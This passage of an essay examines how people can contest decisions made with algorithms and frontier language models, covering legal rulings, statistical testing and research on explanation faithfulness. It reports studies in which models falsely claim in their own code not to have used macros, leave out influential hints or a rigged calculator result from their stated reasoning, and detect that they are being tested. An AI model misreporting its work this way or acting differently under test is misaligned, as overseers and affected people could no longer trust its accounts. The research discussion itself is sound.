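Stewart (2026), an independent researcher, provides the only numbers on how challengers' access to evidence relates to their success. For *Beyond Explanation*, he used legal databases, regulators' announcements, journalism and campaign groups to collect 168 disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. They cover employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms. For each dispute, he recorded whether the challengers had full, partial or no access to evidence about the system. He counted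 a dispute as a success if it led to a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

Forty-eight disputes were still open and 120 had ended. Among those that had ended, challengers with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 percent), compared with 1 of 11 (9 percent) for those without access. That one success was in California, where public and political pressure reversed mass lockouts in the unemployment system.

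Stewart also rated the explanations people had received. Among people who had access to evidence, the success rate was 94 percent for those with a detailed explanation, 92 percent for those with a partial one and 94 percent for those with none. All four disputes in which people had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed. He concludes that access to evidence matters far more than the quality of the explanation.

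In six disputes, challengers had full access to the evidence but still lost to online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He therefore argues that a claimant must first get the evidence and then have a claim that the law recognises.

The difference between 93 and 9 percent is weak evidence that access causes success. Stewart himself says it "almost certainly reflects selection effects". Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop theirs. Companies may settle when their documents look bad. Judges may order disclosure more readily in strong cases, and experienced lawyers choose them, so the strength of a case could produce both the access and the success. Resources matter too, since government agencies had access in every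 resolved case they brought.

The sample also includes events that were never lawsuits. For example, it counts Amazon's decision to abandon a hiring tool after an internal audit as a success with full access.

The comparison group contains only 11 disputes without access, so one more success would have doubled the success rate to 18 percent. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for this group, with 13 disputes in another table and 14 in the full list of cases. The difference between 11 and 14 could come from the disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, which the text describes as failures despite access but the list records as disputes without access. Of the 14, three failed because of arbitration clauses and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action. Better evidence about the algorithm might not have changed any of these five results.

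Stewart classified all the disputes alone. Two weeks later he reclassified 50 of them and gave the same answer on access for 47 and on outcome for 48. He was therefore consistent, but another researcher might not agree with him. He lists SyRI as a success with full access, although the Dutch court could not verify the model and refused the claimants' request to see it. Counting SyRI as a case without access would raise the success rate for such cases to 2 in 12, or 17 percent. He lists Loomis as having no access, although Loomis had his scores and the answers behind some of them, which seems to fit the paper's definition of partial access.

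SyRI also exposes a problem with the theory, because a claimant can win when evidence is missing if the authority bears the burden of proof. The survey leaves out Houston's teachers, who settled after a judge took much the same view of their secret scores. Lack of access harms claimants most in courts that expect them to prove the error.

### Whether people need explanations or evidence

Despite these flaws, the survey points to a real difference between having a decision explained and being able to contest it. Stewart points out that a person who learns her risk score was 0.73 may understand the decision perfectly and still be unable to verify the score or produce evidence against it. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, by Dignum, Michael and colleagues, similarly argues that contesting a decision takes more than an explanation.

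*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reports that counterfactual explanations have become the standard way in machine learning research to help people understand algorithmic decisions. Stewart objects that the organisation chooses which facts to vary. He imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring program rejects because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. The employer could truthfully say that she would have passed if she had listed newer technical skills. But changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 would have raised her score to 0.71, which suggests that the program penalises older applicants. An employer is unlikely to volunteer that counterfactual, so Stewart wants people to be able to test altered inputs themselves.

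*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) questions whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people enough support to contest that decision. One successful challenge can also help many others by uncovering a systemic error, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes. This happened in the Idaho case.

People usually need an explanation before they can contest a decision, and few can afford a lawsuit as long as the one in Idaho. If a clerk mistyped someone's income, a clear letter explaining the decision would help that person more than a right to test the software.

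Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that American law demands much less than many critics of opaque algorithms suppose, and that machine learning can meet those demands. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public look into the government's files, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to give reasons. Neither has ever been total. In their view, a government can satisfy procedural due process by disclosing what the algorithm predicts and what goal it pursues, together with:

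- the data it holds about the person, so that they can correct mistakes
- how often the algorithm is wrong on a set of test cases
- the results of checks that the program ran as intended

If a dispute depends on a trade secret, a judge can inspect it in a closed review. Coglianese and Lehr compare an algorithm with a thermometer: a government can penalise someone for storing food at the wrong temperature if it shows that the thermometer is accurate and that the inspector used it properly.

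They also rely on *Alaska v. Lubchenco*, a 2011 federal trial court ruling. A federal agency had listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered, based on a population model that predicted a 26 percent risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska complained that the agency had picked this model arbitrarily from many. The court upheld the listing because independent scientists had reviewed the model and Alaska had not proposed a better one. The court did not ask for the underlying data or for anyone to replicate the results.

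The comparison works better for general policies than for individual decisions. The court was reviewing a forecast about a whole population of whales, and American judges usually defer to agencies on technical judgements of that kind. But a woman whose care budget falls needs to know why hers fell. With her own data, she could spot a wrong entry, but an error rate and proof that the program ran correctly would not show which entry had lowered her budget. An authority using a complex learned model might therefore struggle to satisfy the appeal rulings against Idaho and Florida by providing what Coglianese and Lehr list.

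Coglianese and Lehr's list is also harder to satisfy than it looks. They think accuracy is unlikely to be an obstacle, because agencies adopt machine learning to make better predictions. But Idaho, the Canadian prison service and South Wales Police all relied on their tools without properly checking how well they worked.

The strongest argument for Coglianese and Lehr's approach is that the alternative to an opaque program is often an official who also makes mistakes. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* describes well-documented errors and biases in human administration. If a court bars an accurate system because nobody can explain it, more people may receive wrong decisions. An authority that makes this argument should have to compare the program's error rate with that of its own staff on similar cases.

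Even a favourable comparison would not settle an individual claim, because a program that gets 5 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong still makes 500 mistakes.

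## What a frontier model can disclose about its decisions

An authority can measure a frontier model's error rate much as it would any other program's, but explaining a single decision is harder. Suppose a city lets a large language model decide applications for emergency rent grants. The model reads a file of payslips, letters and caseworkers' notes, writes out its reasoning, and refuses an applicant named Marta. The city could disclose the model's weights and code, its training data, the prompt and logs, its written reasoning, an analysis of its internal steps, or the results of tests. These would help explain different aspects of the refusal, though some would explain very little.

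### Why a language model is harder to explain

The French welfare agency's risk score has a published weight for each fact it uses. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Young (2026) tested in *Lie to Me*, has 671 billion learned weights, and none of them is the weight for unpaid rent. A language model turns a file into long lists of numbers, combines them with its weights in many layers, and turns the result back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the intermediate numbers, called activations, to brain activity and says that people cannot easily decode them. The effect of a fact also depends on the rest of the file, so Marta's unpaid rent might count as evidence of need in one file and of unreliability in another.

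The output can vary too. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. One different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different decision. The city can set the software to always pick the most likely word, which reduces the variation but does not always remove it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different outputs for the same input, and that its explanations of those outputs can also vary. Michigan's fraud software was often wrong, but it would have made the same mistake each time it processed the same data.

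Finally, the vendor may change the model. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 behaved quite differently than it had in an earlier study, and could not rule out that the online service had updated it in between. If the city had recorded only the product's name, a court hearing Marta's case a year later could not rule out an update either.

### Weights, code and training data

As with other learned models, the source code would reveal little about why Marta lost, even if a court ordered its release as one did for Civio in Spain. Disclosing the city's own code around the model would be more useful because it could expose ordinary mistakes, such as cutting off long files before the page with her eviction notice.

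Nobody can read the weights as rules, but an expert who has them can run the exact version that decided Marta's application as often as necessary, even after the vendor has withdrawn it. The expert can also examine the model's internal steps. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for partly tracing these steps in popular models whose weights are public. Vendors of closed models will resist handing over their weights, but if Marta only needs tests, the vendor could keep the old version running and let her expert use it.

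Training data can show where a model's behaviour came from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and later found such data. They knew what to look for because they had first analysed the model's activations. Marta's lawyer would have no such lead and far too much text to read. An expert could check the fraud cases behind a risk score for bad past decisions, but the lawyer could not do the same with this text because little of it would concern rent grants.

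### The prompt and the logs

The closest thing to a written rule is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every file. In it, the city might state that savings above €5,000 rule out a grant and that the model must ignore nationality. Anyone can read these instructions and compare them with the law.

A single line in a prompt can stop a model from disclosing a problem. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model invented a file name when using a software tool. The system prompt had told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. If the city tells its model to answer only "grant" or "refuse", the model might likewise fail to report a missing payslip.

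But the existence of an instruction does not prove that the model followed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training exercise in which Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros, a kind of shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not.

The city should log the full input, model version, settings, reasoning and output of every run. An expert could then repeat the decision and might find a simple fault, such as someone else's payslip in Marta's file. If the input was correct, the log will not show which part of it led to the decision.

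### How often the stated reasoning leaves out what mattered

The chain of thought is the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer with the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

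In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion shifted models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention those cues. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hints also tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

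Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The share of influential hints acknowledged in the reasoning ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or because the counting method differed. Classifying the same responses by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent.

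How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, hints presented as a professor's opinion 53.9 percent of the time, and hints presented as the model's own previous answer 35.5 percent of the time. Benefit files are full of opinions and earlier decisions. If a caseworker has written that Marta seems dishonest, these results suggest that the note could influence the model without appearing in its reasoning.

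The account the applicant receives may be even less complete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8 percent neither did. A city that sends Marta only the final answer may therefore withhold the reasoning, the most informative part of the record, although she could not fully rely on it.

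Ordering the model to report every influence does not solve the problem. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 leading models in December 2025. They mentioned hints in 20.7 percent of trials, though this figure includes trials where the hint had no effect and the model had less reason to mention it. When the models were told to report hints, the rate rose to 100 percent, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2 percent of trials that contained none. Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it may have counted some replies saying there was no hint as reports of one. The instruction also made the models' answers less accurate.

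*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) reports an experiment closer to what public authorities do, in which seven models assessed job, loan and university applications. The experiment compared their decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In one loan application, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's reasoning for refusing the loan was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, but its reasoning for approving it was that a good credit record outweighed the same debts. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

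Most of the unmentioned effects the researchers found were between 1.5 and 6 points. Those involving gender and race favoured women and minority applicants. An official reviewing either loan decision alone would have seen a sensible argument based on real figures. The influence of religion became visible only when the researchers compared the two decisions.

### The case for taking explanations seriously

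Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and may be incomplete without being false. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so any readable account must leave things out. When Zaman and Srivastava drew up to 16 chains of thought for the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint rose to about 90 percent for one small model but stayed below half for two others. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were hidden labels or visual marks.

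This is a fair objection to calling the models deceptive, but it is a weaker defense of the city. Marta receives one explanation, not 16. If it leaves out that her nationality counted against her, it is inadequate even if everything in it is true.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helps another model predict what the first will do in similar cases. This held for every model tested, and for the best ones, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation could therefore help Marta decide which facts to dispute or test, even though most of the prediction errors remain.

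Asking the model afterwards to explain a refusal may add little. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. The researchers found no sign that a model had private knowledge of its own workings, though they note that earlier studies disagree. A court can ask an official what they remember considering, but a language model asked the same question may only generate a plausible explanation from the file.

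### Tracing a model's internal steps

Researchers can also study the computation directly, a field known as interpretability. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

1. They built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to concepts that people recognise.
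2. For one prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the next word.
3. They grouped related features and labelled them by hand.
4. They suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the map predicted.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than the model's own account, because changing an intermediate step changed the answer.

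The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A trained person usually needed one to two hours for each successful case, plus time to confirm the result. Automation can speed up the labelling. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features, and it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 simple questions about capitals. But these questions have one obvious intermediate step, unlike a decision about a rent grant.

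Mistakes on longer and messier tasks are harder to trace. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a related method to trace the mistakes of small models on standard benchmarks. They needed cases where a single wrong word led to the mistake and a different word would have corrected it. Depending on the benchmark, only 17 to 41 percent of the failures qualified. The lowest figure was for tasks with an average input of over 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the closest in length to a thick benefits file. Many of the qualifying mathematical mistakes remained unexplained.

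Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid some of this work by training a model to translate activations into ordinary sentences. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the calculator's different result. The translations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and a separate trace supported this. But the translations often include false details, such as quotations that are not in the text, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

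Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this tool and two others help explain ordinary behaviour. They gave a strong model a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it whether the change would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The translations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the change altered the behaviour. The models they studied were much smaller than frontier models, but the negative result is still informative because all four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools.

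These methods cannot yet supply the reasons for a refusal like Marta's. If the model writes its reasoning first, tracing the word "refuse" may lead back only to an earlier sentence saying that her savings are too high, and the expert must then explain that sentence. Even a complete trace would show only what caused the refusal, and the city would still have to identify the legal condition that Marta failed to meet.

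A trace could be more useful as evidence against the city. If suppressing the features for nationality turned the refusal into a grant, the city could hardly argue that her savings alone explained the refusal. Finding no such features would prove much less. Lindsey and colleagues see a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss an important computation when used to look for dangerous reasoning, and it could miss discrimination in the same way.

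### Sixty refusals and sixty-five

People can test a model's behaviour without understanding how the model works. Karvonen and colleagues asked a model to explain a short program, and it misstated the program's output in 26 of 30 runs. After they renamed two misleading terms in the program, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. Suppose a tenants' association suspects that the city's model treats people born abroad less favourably. The association's expert runs Marta's file 100 times, and the model refuses her in 60. The expert then changes only her birthplace, from the city to a foreign town, and gets 65 refusals in another 100 runs.

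The association might call this discrimination, but the difference could easily be luck. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.068

or 6.8 percentage points. The observed gap of 5 points is smaller than that. If birthplace made no difference, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would appear nearly half the time.

To plan a better test, the expert must choose two error rates. A significance level of 5 percent means accepting a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none. A power of 80 percent means having an 80 percent chance of finding a difference that is really there. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. If the true refusal rates are 60 and 65 percent, the number of runs needed for each version of the file is

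(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

or about 1,500. The number falls quickly as the difference grows.

| True refusal rates | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 60 and 65 percent | About 1,470 |
| 60 and 70 percent | About 350 |
| 60 and 80 percent | About 80 |

Three thousand runs are not many for a computer and would cost €150 at an assumed five cents each. If the expert tests 20 facts, the cost rises and so does the risk of a false alarm, because at a 5 percent significance threshold, on average one of 20 irrelevant facts will appear to matter by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold for each fact.

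They also ran each version of up to 2,500 applications once, which measures a fact's average effect across applicants. Running Marta's file repeatedly measures that fact's effect on someone in her position. An average effect of 4 points could come from a much larger effect on borderline applicants and none on everyone else, so a court considering one person's claim may need the repeated runs.

Either test can mislead if the altered file differs from the original in more than one way. A foreign birthplace might clash with a school certificate in the file, and the model might react to the inconsistency. The model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 even when the model's text hardly ever mentioned being tested. Real files are therefore safer than obviously invented ones. The expert must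 also use the same model version, prompt and settings as the city.

### What the test proves

If the expert runs each version 1,500 times and still finds refusal rates of 60 and 65 percent, this is good evidence that the birthplace itself makes a refusal more likely. That holds even if the model's written reasoning cites savings in every run and never mentions birthplace, just as it left out religion in most of the changed loan decisions.

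The test can also help the city. If the two rates were the same after 1,500 runs each, the true difference would probably be less than about 3.5 percentage points. That would be better evidence than an instruction in the prompt to ignore birthplace, though it would not prove that birthplace had no effect.

The test does not show that birthplace caused a particular refusal. If a foreign birthplace never helps an applicant, about 60 of every 65 refusals would have happened anyway. The test also does not show whether the influence is lawful. A 5-point effect would be serious for birthplace, but the same effect might be too small for savings if the law makes savings decisive.

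The expert's first 100 runs may be even more damaging to the city. Given the same file each time, the model refused Marta 60 times and approved her 40 times. A letter saying that her savings ruled out a grant does not easily explain the 40 approvals. A counterfactual explanation, which the EU's Court of Justice suggested might be enough for a credit score, has the same problem. The city could not truthfully say that Marta would have received the grant with €500 less in savings. It could say only how much her chances would have improved, and it would need repeated runs to know that.

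## Applying the courts' standards to frontier models

Suppose Ruth has multiple sclerosis and receives 30 hours a week of paid help at home. At her yearly review, the benefits office sends her 140-page file to a vendor's frontier model and asks how many hours she needs. The model recommends 18 and writes a page of reasons. An official named Moss, who has 25 files to finish that day, reads the page and signs the decision. He writes to Ruth that he is cutting her hours because she can now prepare her own meals.

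Ruth is invented, but a lawyer could apply each court's standard to her case as if she lived in that court's country. Her file contains an occupational therapist's note that she "prepares meals with her daughter's help". The model's page of reasons left out the daughter, who has since moved away. The office keeps the file, the letter and the name of the vendor's product, but not the prompt, the model version or the page of reasons.

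### What the office would have to change

The letter would fail Idaho's due process standard, even though it gives a specific reason that Ruth could answer. The Idaho court rejected notices that left people unable to tell whether their condition had changed or the method had. Ruth cannot tell either, because an official worked out her hours last year and a model did this year. The office could check by running last year's file through the model. If the model recommends about 18 hours for that file too, Ruth has probably not improved, and the letter gives the wrong reason. The Idaho court also ordered regular testing, so the office would need to compare the model's recommendations with those of experienced assessors on a few hundred files. With good logs and tests, the office could meet this standard.

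*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. A federal trial court in West Virginia found no "ascertainable standards" and objected that nobody had told her which factors the algorithm included. Unlike a budget formula, a language model has no list of factors for a vendor to disclose. An agency that used one would have to write the standards itself, for example by stating how many hours of care each need is worth.

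Italian judges would probably reject the recommendation even if the office kept perfect logs. Under their knowability requirement, the authority must be able to state, as a legal rule, how a program reaches its decisions and which priorities it applies. Nobody can extract such a rule from a frontier model's weights. The office could avoid the problem by using the model only to find the passages about meals, washing and mobility, with page numbers. A published table would then convert the needs that Moss confirmed into hours. Moss could check the passages, and Ruth could check the arithmetic. The model might still miss a passage, but Ruth could point to the page it missed.

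The French ban on self-revising algorithms is easier to satisfy. It covers only decisions based solely on an algorithm, and Moss signed this one. If a court treated his signature as a formality, the office would have to show that it controlled changes to the model. It could do so with a contract that fixes the version and lets the office test any replacement first. But French law also entitles Ruth to learn the parameters and weights applied to her case, even when an official took part in the decision. The office cannot meet that duty with a language model, even if it keeps extensive logs.

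Whether the GDPR right to an explanation applies depends on how heavily Moss relied on the model. If he and his colleagues nearly always sign its recommendations, the recommendation may count as the decision, as the credit score did in *SCHUFA*. The office would then have to explain the procedure it actually applied to Ruth's data. The model's page of reasons is poor evidence of that procedure, since such reasoning often omits what influenced the result. Repeated runs would be better evidence. Suppose the model recommends a cut in 170 of 200 runs on the original file, but in only 30 of 200 when the note makes clear that the daughter has left. The office could truthfully tell Ruth that the recommendation depended mostly on the note about meals. A court might accept this as a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU was considering a credit score, not a recommendation that varies from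 run to run.

The Spanish ruling on source code would help Ruth least. It concerned a state-written program that made decisions without giving reasons, so a court could easily hold that it doesn't cover a vendor's model that advises an official. The code also wouldn't explain the 18 hours, so she would do better to ask for the prompt. If the office had told the model to look for signs that people need less help, that instruction could matter more than anything in the vendor's code.

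The British duty to check suits frontier models best, because an office can carry it out without understanding how the model works. Ruth's office has never tested the model for bias, so it is almost certainly in breach now, whatever the vendor has told it. It could take a few hundred real files, change only the claimant's sex or ethnicity, and compare the recommendations. It should also compare types of disability, since a model might underestimate a condition that, like Ruth's, varies from week to week. It would need to repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

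### Language models in real disputes

The best-documented dispute over a language model in public decisions concerns the cancelled American humanities grants. Judge McMahon released her 143-page *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) on 7 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). She quotes the prompt in which Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's new pavilion, because it would be "inclusive", and for a project to digitise old concert recordings, because it would share cultural heritage. Neither Fox nor the colleague who worked with him read the grant applications.

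McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied these reasons to match what it inferred Fox wanted. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the words "at all" in the prompt largely explain the answers. The prompt was therefore very useful evidence, and reading it required no access to the model.

The grantees could not have learned any of this from their letters, which mainly cited a change in priorities. DOGE staff drafted and sent the letters under the name of the agency's acting chairman, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, Fox and his colleague refused. The government then gave the court a record of the decision containing 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller record, the government produced about 3,700 more. A similar order against Ruth's office would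 be much less useful, because the office never kept the prompt.

The government also argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked it, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and kept the grant. Ruth's lawyer could ask the benefits office to name a similar case for Moss.

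A Canadian immigration case is closer to Ruth's, though it never reached a ruling. Kémy Adé, a postdoctoral research fellow, applied for permanent residence. The refusal credited her with duties unrelated to her work, such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, Peoples Gazette (2026) reported. According to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the Toronto Star, a notice disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing. It also said that the AI had not made or recommended the decision and that an officer had verified all the generated content, but an officer who had compared the duties with her application should have noticed the error. The department reopened the file when Adé's lawyer asked it to reconsider, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), so no judge has established how the false duties got into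 the refusal.

Canada's Federal Court has so far concentrated on who made the decision. In *AI and accountability*, Karas (2026) finds that the court's recent immigration rulings allow AI to assist decision-makers but not to replace human judgement. In *Haghshenas v Canada*, a man blamed the refusal of his work permit on Chinook, software that helps officers process applications. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the judge found that an officer had made the decision. The immigration department says Chinook does not use AI for decisions, so the ruling is weak guidance for a case like Ruth's, where a model recommended the result.

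People noticed these errors because they were glaring. So were the fake studies in another American case, in which a court ruled against the health department over grant solicitations that cited them (Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026)). Four words missing from a summary of a 140-page file are much easier to overlook, so known disputes probably under-represent mistakes like the one in Ruth's case.

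### Whether AI could make government easier to follow

Some scholars expect AI to make officials' decisions easier to scrutinise. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that agencies have long needed expertise to deal with complicated matters, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for judges and the public to follow. Courts have responded by checking procedure instead of substance, and the procedural requirements have grown. One American air pollution rule took three years to change a single number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments.

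Caputo thinks AI could make government "scrutable" by reducing the work needed to understand it. A rejected disability claimant now often gets a form letter that cites obscure regulations. She could use a model to find out cheaply which evidence was missing and what would help on appeal. Congressional staff could use one to search a huge record by asking questions in ordinary language. Caputo also points out that when a court overturns one biased official's decision, thousands of other officials carry on as before, whereas an improvement to a shared model affects every later case.

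He proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each system, covering its role, its test results for different groups, its known weaknesses and every change to it. If an update materially changed the results, the reasoning or the people affected, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. An agency that passed independent audits would earn "deference to audit", meaning courts would presume the technical side of its decisions reasonable unless a challenger identified a specific flaw.

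The dossier would have required Ruth's office to keep much of the information it failed to record. The presumption is riskier because a model could pass an audit with 97 percent accuracy and still be wrong about Ruth, who would need evidence to show the error.

The main objection to Caputo's optimism is that a fluent explanation may hide the real basis for a decision. Caputo recognises this, and also that officials tend to approve whatever a system recommends. He wants agencies to check every citation against the file and to test the stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. The tests would help Ruth more than the citation check, because the therapist's note does contain the words "prepares meals", and a hurried checker could find them and look no further.

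Caputo replies that officials also make up reasons after deciding, and that they probably make more false statements than people expect. That is fair, but an official who has misunderstood a file will often write a vague or muddled letter, which can alert the reader to a problem. A model can write an equally clear letter whether the decision is right or wrong. As offices use models to write more of their letters, a clear letter becomes weaker evidence that anyone considered the case carefully.

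### Letting people test the system

Ruth could get the evidence she needs by testing the model herself. Stewart proposes that people have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a test version of the system. They could then submit up to 50 altered inputs and see the results, but not the model's internals. The organisation would have to use the version that made the decision, and the law would presume against an organisation that had not kept it. If a change in the input altered the result enough, the person could appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

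Moss's signature would not defeat such an appeal. If the office claimed that he reached his decision independently, Stewart would ask why the office uses the model at all.

Stewart's thresholds suit a program that always gives the same score for the same data. One of them allows an appeal whenever a single alteration turns a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose the model recommends a cut in 60 percent of runs on Ruth's original file. If she changed ten irrelevant details, such as the format of a date, and ran each version once, the chance that at least one run would recommend no cut is

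1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.994

or more than 99 percent. She could appeal almost every time, even though none of the details mattered.

Fifty runs are also too few to detect most real effects. If Ruth used all of them to test one fact, with 25 runs for each version of the file, she could reliably detect a rise in the rate of recommended cuts from 60 to about 92 percent, but not a much smaller one (assuming a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power). She would probably miss a rise from 60 to 75 percent, which would matter a great deal to her.

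A better rule would limit how many facts she can test and require the office to run each version hundreds of times. Stewart says regulators could adjust the limit of 50, which he chose partly to stop people from mapping a system's boundaries. With unlimited runs, someone might learn which medical phrases produce more hours and pass them on to doctors. Stewart also suggests publicly funded testing services for people without technical skills. These services could reduce this risk by running the tests themselves and reporting only the results relevant to the person's own case.

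Organisations could cheat by making a system behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and logs of any difference between the two. A frontier model could behave better in tests without anyone intending it, since it may detect that it is being tested.

With these changes, the proposal would be a valuable addition to the law because it works even if nobody can interpret the model. Legislatures would also need to require logging of prompts and versions, since Ruth cannot rerun a decision that the office did not record. A test also wouldn't establish how many hours she needs, because somebody has to visit her and see how she manages without her daughter to work that out.

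### Risks that no claimant can bring to court

Ruth's neighbour Omar worries that the same model could help criminals attack hospital computers. Most courts would not hear his claim, because the model has decided nothing about him. Courts can apply this requirement narrowly, as in the humanities case. McMahon let people sue over grants they had lost, but she had earlier dismissed claims about staff cuts, closed programmes and future funding, partly because the claimants lacked standing. Some countries let organisations sue in the general interest, as the Netherlands did over SyRI, but the organisation must still identify a law that someone has broken.

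A victory for Ruth would do little for Omar, because the court might stop one benefits office from using the model, but the vendor could go on selling it to everyone else. The evidence would concern disability files, not how the model responds to requests to write malicious software. Stewart also accepts that his testing right covers individual disputes but not systemic harms.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models without waiting for a claimant. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents and, if these are not enough to assess compliance, evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms. For either kind of evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming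 interface or other technical means, including source code. If necessary, it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Other regulators can examine different parts of the problem.

| Regulator | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | General-purpose models and their documentation | It enforces the provider's duties and does not correct decisions like Ruth's |
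| National authorities under the AI Act | Documents and data for high-risk systems, and source code if other checks are not enough | The main duties for benefit systems do not start until December 2027 |
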